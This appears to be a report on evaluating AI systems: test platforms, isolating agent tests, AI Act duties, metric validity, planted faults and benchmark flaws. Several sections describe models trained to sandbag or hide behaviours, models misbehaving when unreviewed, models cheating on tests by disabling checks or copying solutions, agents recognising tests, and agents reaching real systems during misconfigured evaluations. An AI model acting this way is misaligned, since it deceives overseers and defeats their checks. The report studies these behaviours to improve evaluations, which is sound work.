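Dioptra is a free test platform from the US standards institute, NIST. NIST's *Motivation* page explains that researchers often test a defence under narrow conditions, so they cannot tell whether it works against other attacks or with other models or datasets. Testing every combination of just five attacks, four defences, three models and two datasets takes 120 experiments. Dioptra lets researchers swap these parts, and it tracks each experiment and stores snapshots of the inputs so that others can repeat it. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page for release 1.1.0, the platform is intended for developers, for buyers who test a model before acquiring it, and for auditors. Users have to log in, but the page lists finer access controls as "coming soon", so a laboratory with several competing clients should probably give each one a separate installation.

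*PARMA* (Pintz, Becker and Mock, 2024) is a design for an assessment platform. It considers how companies, makers of test tools and auditors might work together, and derives technical requirements from this, such as automated, repeatable tests and support for different models and datasets. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the design leaves the choice of tests, data formats and machines to whoever builds the platform. A national authority could use it to plan its own system, but the skin-lesion laboratory needs a platform it can install.

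AI Verify, from Singapore, combines software tests with questions about how an organisation works. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 principles and 106 process checks, including 17 for safety, 14 for security and only one for explainability. The guide to version 2.0 of the toolkit lists 85 checks, so a report should state which version it used. Organisations answer process checks with evidence such as a written policy. This can show that a company has thought about a risk, but a company with excellent policies can still have a model that relies on irrelevant features such as rulers.

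According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, the technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness for conventional models. They do not cover security, so a company would rely on the process checks for its security results unless it added its own tool. The toolkit requires the model as a stored file, which the laboratory should scan before loading.

AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains that users of AI Verify design the report first, and the charts they include determine which tests they have to run. This saves work and makes them consider early what readers need, but it also makes it easy to leave out charts that might reflect badly on the system. Ready-made templates reduce this risk if the authority chooses the template.

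For the skin-lesion laboratory, the four compare roughly as follows:

| | What it offers | What the laboratory would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Ten plug-ins, shared results, reports for several audiences | Pixel attacks, membership tests |
| Dioptra | Repeatable experiments, with security as the first focus | Reports for doctors and lawyers, permissions for each role |
| PARMA | A design for cooperation between organisations | The software and all tests |
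| AI Verify | Fairness, explainability and robustness tests; process checks | Security tests |

Buscemi and colleagues also compared their system with PARMA, AI Verify and four other tools, but not with Dioptra, and rated their own highest. They wrote the 11 requirements themselves, partly from experience with that system, so the comparison is more useful as a list of features than as a ranking.

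### Keeping a test away from real systems

A classifier such as version B only returns an answer, but the hospital's letter-sorting agent can also book appointments. If the laboratory tested the agent on the real calendar, each successful attack would take a slot from a patient. An agent that looks for security flaws can do far more damage if it reaches the wrong computer during a test.

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In August it announced changes, including a temporary halt to some security evaluations. A laboratory should not rely on a model to notice such a mistake, because if the instructions describe an exercise, the model may treat a real company's server as part of it.

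The laboratory can put up separate barriers around the network, the credentials and the targets:

- **Network.** The test environment blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list. The block has to include name look-ups and software downloads, which people easily forget. Before the test, someone inside the environment tries to contact an outside server that the laboratory owns. The attempt should fail and raise an alarm.
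- **Credentials.** The agent gets new accounts that work only in the test system and expire when the test ends. Settings copied from the hospital may contain real passwords, so the laboratory runs a secret scanner on them first.
- **Targets.** The agent works with a copy of the calendar that contains invented patients. Every machine has a name ending in ".test", which the internet's rules reserve for testing. If the network barrier fails, a request to "calendar.test" should find no public server, whereas a made-up company name might belong to a real company.

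Each barrier limits the damage if another fails. An agent that escapes the network with a test account still cannot log in to the real hospital. The laboratory also needs someone who can stop the test at any time. It should rehearse the shutdown, because OpenAI's training run in September continued for about two and a half hours after the alarm.

The Configurator keeps credentials separate inside its execution engine and authenticates the connections between its components. Buscemi and colleagues leave network separation, the storage of secrets, security updates and monitoring to the organisation that hosts the software. Installing it therefore does not isolate a test, so the test plan should name who sets up the barriers and who checks them.

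### Which legal duties the evidence serves

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out what high-risk systems need. A laboratory evaluation can contribute to all of these duties, though to some much more than others:

| Article | Subject | What version B's evaluation could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Threat model, failed checks, risks of untested scenarios |
| 10 | Data governance | Origin and labelling of the test photographs, results for each clinic |
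| 11 | Technical documentation | Test plan, settings and report |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Little, since the system itself must record events while in use |
| 13 | Information for users | Measured limits, such as the loss of accuracy under strong blur |
| 14 | Human oversight | The dermatologist's review, but not doctors' behaviour in practice |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Error rates, disturbance tests and attacks |

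Passing the laboratory's tests does not show that version B complies with the Act. A formal conformity assessment has its own procedures, and Buscemi and colleagues note that the technical standards for it are still unfinished.

The duties also start later than the original Act required. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. The later date covers products under the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as machinery, toys and lifts (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). The original Annex I also includes medical devices, so the later date probably applies to version B if it counts as one. The team should have a lawyer confirm this, and should keep the laboratory's plan,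 logs and photographs because an assessor in 2028 may ask how B performed in 2026.

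## Testing whether the evaluation is right

An assessor who reads the laboratory's report on version B in 2028 will have to trust the tools behind its figures. Those tools can mislead in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

| Question | How it could go wrong for version B | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software compute the metric correctly? | The adapter swaps the two classes | Run it on a case with a known answer |
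| Does the metric track the property? | The map highlights the ruler whether or not the model uses it | Run it on models with and without a planted fault |
| Does the laboratory result predict behaviour in use? | Clinic staff photograph lesions from further away | Compare the prediction with what happens later |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The guide uses the usual terms for the last two questions. An evaluation has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. Getting the same result every time doesn't show that an evaluation has either kind of validity.

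### Known answers and misleading metrics

Small cases that can be worked out by hand are enough to test the software. For example, a Shapley tool must return 0.5 for the ruler and 0.2 for the lesion from the four scores of the two-feature case. An attack on the three-feature linear classifier, whose certified limit is 0.08, must fail when each feature may change by 0.07 and succeed when each may change by 0.09. The laboratory needs both checks because a broken attack would also fail at 0.07.

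A correctly calculated metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compares detectors that search training data for poisoned images. One detector had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve than another (0.959 against 0.951) but retrieved only about half as many poisoned images. The attack still worked far better after retraining without the images the first detector chose than after retraining without those the second chose (67.3 against 25.7 on the study's scale, where lower is better).

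This can happen because the area under the ROC curve measures the whole ranking, while an auditor has time to check only the top. In the invented team's data, 50 of 40,000 photographs are poisoned. A detector that ranks all 50 just below 1,200 clean photographs has a high area of 0.97, but a dermatologist who inspects the top 500 will find no poisoned photographs. The laboratory should therefore judge a detector by how well it works for the team's purpose, which is to remove photographs and retrain.

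### Planting a fault on purpose

To find out whether a check detects a fault, the laboratory needs some models it knows have the fault and others it knows don't. For example, it might want to test whether measuring the share of attribution outside the lesion can detect models that rely on rulers.

1. **Build matched pairs.** An engineer trains 40 pairs of models. The two models in a pair share their code, settings and random seed, and the same number of their training photographs show a ruler. In the faulty model's data, most rulers lie beside suspicious lesions. In the sound model's data, rulers are equally common beside both kinds.
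2. **Confirm the fault with another test.** Pasting in a ruler has to change at least 25% of the faulty model's answers and at most 5% of the sound one's. The engineer replaces any pair that misses these limits. Using the attribution check itself for this step would guarantee that it looks good.
3. **Hide the key.** A custodian gives the files random names, removes training logs and dates, and doesn't tell the tester how many models are faulty.
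4. **Run the check.** The tester sets the threshold beforehand, using other models, and records a verdict on every file.
5. **Open the key and count.**

These are the invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 34 | 6 |
| Sound models | 6 | 34 |

The check detects 85% of the faulty models and raises a false alarm on 15% of the sound ones. In the experiment, 34 of the 40 alarms were true, but only because half the models were faulty. If 5% of the team's real candidates rely on rulers, the share of true alarms is

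$$\frac{0.05\times0.85}{0.05\times0.85+0.95\times0.15}\approx23\%$$

Among 2,000 candidates, the check would flag 85 of the 100 faulty models and 285 of the 1,900 sound ones. Most of the flagged models would be sound, so an alarm should start an investigation, such as the pasted-ruler test, instead of blocking the release by itself. If there is no alarm, the chance of a fault falls from 5% to about 0.9%.

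Catching every faulty model would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 26%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 82%. But showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% requires testing about 300 sound models without an alarm. With only 40 faulty and 40 sound models, the 95% intervals are wide (70% to 94% for detection, 6% to 30% for false alarms), so the share of alarms that are correct could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%.

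The 5% is also a guess. The team can improve the estimate by fully investigating a random sample of past candidate models, including some that passed the check. If it investigates only flagged models, it won't learn how many faulty ones the check missed.

The 85% applies to one fault at one strength. The laboratory should repeat the experiment with a weaker link between rulers and diagnoses, and with other faults, such as the yellowish tint, which the attribution check would probably miss. Detectors in the TrojAI programme likewise often did well on one round's models and poorly on another's.

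### Blind audits of language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults on a larger scale. They made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

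An automated investigator, also a language model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied opening texts for the model under investigation to continue.

The tools' success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A laboratory that had tested its tools only on the easy models would have greatly overestimated them.

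Some tools lowered the investigator's success rate. When it received summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing program, had held with each model, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The investigator became better at spotting models that agree with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs instead of 17) but worse at spotting excessive concern for animal welfare (37 instead of 60), partly because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own. So a tool that finds useful evidence when tested alone may not improve the complete evaluation.

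All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. The investigator must also make ten guesses per model, so it would report ten faults in any model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well as faulty ones. For the main exercise, one team prepared five models and trained two of them to score below their real ability on some tests. The other three had harmless oddities, such as switching languages. The testers, who did not know which were which, spent 160 working hours on the models. They wrongly flagged all three sound models and missed one of the faulty ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. With further methods and another 80 hours, they got two right.

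Tossing a coin would have got two or three of the five models right on average. But five models and one team of testers are far too few to estimate detection rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, even counting the five simpler models from a trial round. The preparers also tried to fool the testers, which probably made the faults harder to find than accidental ones. The exercise is still a good reason to include odd but harmless models, because real candidates have oddities too.

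Matched pairs can also show that a common test doesn't work. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five faulty models and five controls. Each faulty model misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour without that cue, collecting 100 answers per model for each, and the faulty models showed it no more often than the controls.

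They then trained all ten models on obvious examples of the behaviour, but allowed only a small part of each network to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. When 5% of the parameters could change, every faulty model showed the behaviour more strongly than its control. To compare models that learn at different rates, the method divides the score $e$ after limited training by the score after unrestricted training:

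$$R=\frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

Here $M_{t,p}$ is the model after $t$ training steps in which a fraction $p$ of the parameters could change.

Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident, so Kane and colleagues also tried the method on a fault nobody had planted. Another group had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but its search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging, but Kane and colleagues knew which behaviour to expect, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

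They also screened the AuditBench models before using them and kept seven that clearly showed the planted behaviour. Testers need to confirm that a planted fault is present, because if a supposedly faulty model behaves normally, a check that rightly passes it will appear to have missed a fault.

### Repeating a measurement

A check should give nearly the same result when nothing relevant has changed. To measure the variation, the laboratory repeats the pixel attack on version B and changes one thing at a time (invented results):

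| What changes | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0–60.1% |
| Graphics processor | 59.9–60.2% |
| Random seed of the attack | 59.4–60.6% |
| Release of the attack library | 57.2–60.0% |
| Random seed of the training | 54–63% |

Version A scores 55% in this test, so B's five-point lead is larger than the variation in the first four rows. The last row shows that B's training procedure sometimes produces a model worse than A, although the version of B that the clinics will receive is better than A.

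Results from language models vary more. NAAIMES warns that answers can differ even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable next word. This can happen, for example, because the provider processes requests in batches. Providers may also serve the same model with compressed weights or a shorter input limit. A tester can catch some of these problems by running a few test items first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

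*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's third joint exercise, in which agents based on two models attempted each of 79 computer-security puzzles ten times. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles (57%) in only some of its attempts, and the other did the same with 39 (49%). For these puzzles, a single attempt is weak evidence of what the agent can do.

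The measured success rate depends heavily on whether success means solving a puzzle in a single attempt or at least once in several. If an agent solves a puzzle with probability $q$ in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q=20\%$ and ten attempts, that is 89%. The 20% figure suits a hospital agent that gets one chance per letter, and the 89% figure suits an attacker who can keep trying.

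Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The likely reason is that repeating a puzzle does not make up for having few puzzles. With $n$ puzzles and $k$ attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between puzzles and $\sigma_w^2$ the variation between attempts at the same one. More attempts shrink only the second term. With invented values of 0.15 and 0.10 and 79 puzzles, the standard error falls from 5.6 points with one attempt to 4.6 with five, but only to 4.5 with ten. A laboratory with time for more runs should therefore add puzzles.

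A model's settings can matter too. One model's success rate fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures tested, while the other hardly changed. (The report's closing advice swaps the two models, so a reader should rely on the detailed results.)

### Comparing laboratories

A laboratory that repeats its own test can repeat its own mistake, so another laboratory should test the same model independently. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates the two earlier joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to November 2024 and February 2025. SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which institutes from Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes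 unanswerable questions.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first result was 6.5 points below the US one. The institutes shared code and transcripts, and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text they allowed. Singapore might never have noticed these measurement faults working alone. The UK and US results still differed by 1.6 points afterwards.

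The SQuAD2.0 figures differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US had spent more time improving its own. All three figures can be correct, but each measures the model's performance with a particular prompt. The model and both tests are now old, but the same problems can affect any new benchmark.

For version B, a second laboratory could write its own adapter and classify 200 of the same photographs. The two laboratories should compare their answers for each photograph, not only their totals. If both use the same attack library, their agreement does not rule out a fault in the library.

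The network has since turned these lessons into shared guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the first guide was complete by the members' meeting in Seoul and that further guidance will focus on agents.

### When the scorer is wrong

Another language model often scores open-ended tasks. Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human annotators on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question sometimes passed, although the humans counted this as a failure.

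A disagreement rate doesn't show how far the final score is off, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the hospital's agent behaves safely in 90 of 200 runs. The judge wrongly fails nine of those safe runs and wrongly passes 28 of the 110 unsafe ones. It therefore reports 109 safe runs, or 54.5% instead of the correct 45%.

If people label a random sample of runs, the hospital can estimate the share $a$ of unsafe runs that the judge passes and the share $b$ of safe runs that it fails. It can then correct the reported rate $r$:

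$$p=\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a=25.5\%$ and $b=10\%$, this recovers the true rate of about 45%. The correction fails if the judge makes different errors in another language or with another agent, so each language and agent needs its own sample. Human labels are also open to doubt, since the annotators disagreed about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

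### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A failed task lowers the model's score even when the task itself was faulty. In one security puzzle, the agent was told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents could often have worked around these problems, so people can use the search to choose which failures to inspect, but not to count how many the environment caused.

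Widely used benchmarks have such faults too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, with SWE-bench Pro because Verified was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and warns that flawed tests can distort the safety cases that depend on them.

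The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that the tasks come from real software projects and can be too strict, too vague or misleading. In the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user who audited the whole set estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some tests accepted only solutions that used the original code's class names, which the model had no way of knowing. The two estimates differ partly because "broken" and "unsolvable" are different standards.

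Broken tasks can reverse a ranking when a model has seen the answers in training (contamination). Suppose 30 of a test's 100 tasks accept only the original solution. A model that has not seen the answers and solves 90% of the other 70 tasks scores 63. A weaker model solves only 80% of those 70, or 56, but scores 76 because it has memorised the original solutions to 20 of the broken tasks. Passing a task that nobody could solve from its description is therefore a useful sign of contamination.

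Version B could have a similar advantage, because it started from a public image model that may have learned from some of the old test photographs. Suppose B gets 92% of the old photographs right and 89% of a new set. The new photographs may be harder, so the laboratory also tests a reference model whose developers never had the old ones. If that model's score falls from 90% to 88.5%, only the remaining 1.5 points of B's three-point drop could be due to contamination.

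### Cheating and recognising a test

A model can also pass an evaluation without solving the task as intended. NAAIMES lists models that disable failing tests, search for answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

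How testers score attempts to cheat can greatly change an evaluation's result. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For one model in June 2026, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

Counting a cheat as a success exaggerates what the model can do legitimately, but counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task without the shortcut. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat the task. Where that isn't possible, testers should decide how to count cheats before they see the results, and report the number of cheats and the score under each way of counting.

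A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues noticed this in at least two of one agent's 156 English-language tasks and five of the other's (about 1% and 3%). In one case, an agent invented personal data for an official application and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. These figures are minimums because they include only cases in which the agent wrote something suggesting it had recognised the test, and they come from models from before 2026. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

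The laboratory's own safety measures can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Giving every machine a name ending in ".test" helps keep the hospital's agent away from real systems, but the agent can read those names. The laboratory could run the same 200 letters with ".test" names and with plain names, such as "calendar", that no public server uses. Suppose hidden instructions lead to urgent bookings for 24 letters with ".test" names and 44 with plain names. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the laboratory should report the higher figure and look for other clues in the test. If it finds no gap, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

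### From the laboratory to the clinic

The evidence that good laboratory results carry over to real use is patchy, and some of it is discouraging. ModelScan caught a much smaller share of the malicious files from a public hub than from a published set. Seah and colleagues' simulated tools also behaved differently from real ones. For example, their imitation of GitHub's search did not support a common search command, so agents failed at something that would have worked on the real site.

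The clinics can test the laboratory's prediction for version B, but they need a way to find the lesions that B misses. If B labels a lesion suspicious, a doctor will probably take a tissue sample and learn whether B was right, but if B wrongly labels it benign, the patient may go home and nobody will learn of the error for months. Looking only at lesions with a tissue sample would therefore make B seem better at finding suspicious lesions than it is. To avoid this, the clinics should send a random sample of the lesions that B labels benign for a second opinion and compare the estimated miss rate with the laboratory's 14%.

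Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that shows whether integrated checks reduce later failures. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, banking and aviation about using generative AI in software development. They propose, as a hypothesis for later studies to test, that trustworthiness depends on how well an organisation's safeguards, including its checks, fit the authority it gives to AI. This is plausible, but the interviews did not measure failures.

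Comparing failures before and after a team adds checks could easily mislead. The team usually adds monitoring too, so it may record more failures because it notices more of them. A fairer experiment would randomly assign each release to a pipeline with all the checks or to one that tests only accuracy. People who don't know the assignments would then count serious failures over the following year. This would be ethical only where a failure could do little harm, which excludes skin-cancer diagnosis.

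A study comparing releases with and without the additional checks would need many releases. If 10% of releases fail seriously without the checks and 5% with them, the study would need about 435 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that releases two models a year could not run such a study, but a large company or a group of hospitals with many low-risk models might.

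It takes less work to test the checks on old models with records of whether they failed after release. A tester who doesn't know the outcomes runs today's checks on each stored model, and someone else counts how many failed releases the checks would have stopped and how many good ones they would have blocked. The checks must not have been developed from the same failures, or they will catch those failures too easily. The result applies only to models that somebody considered good enough to release.
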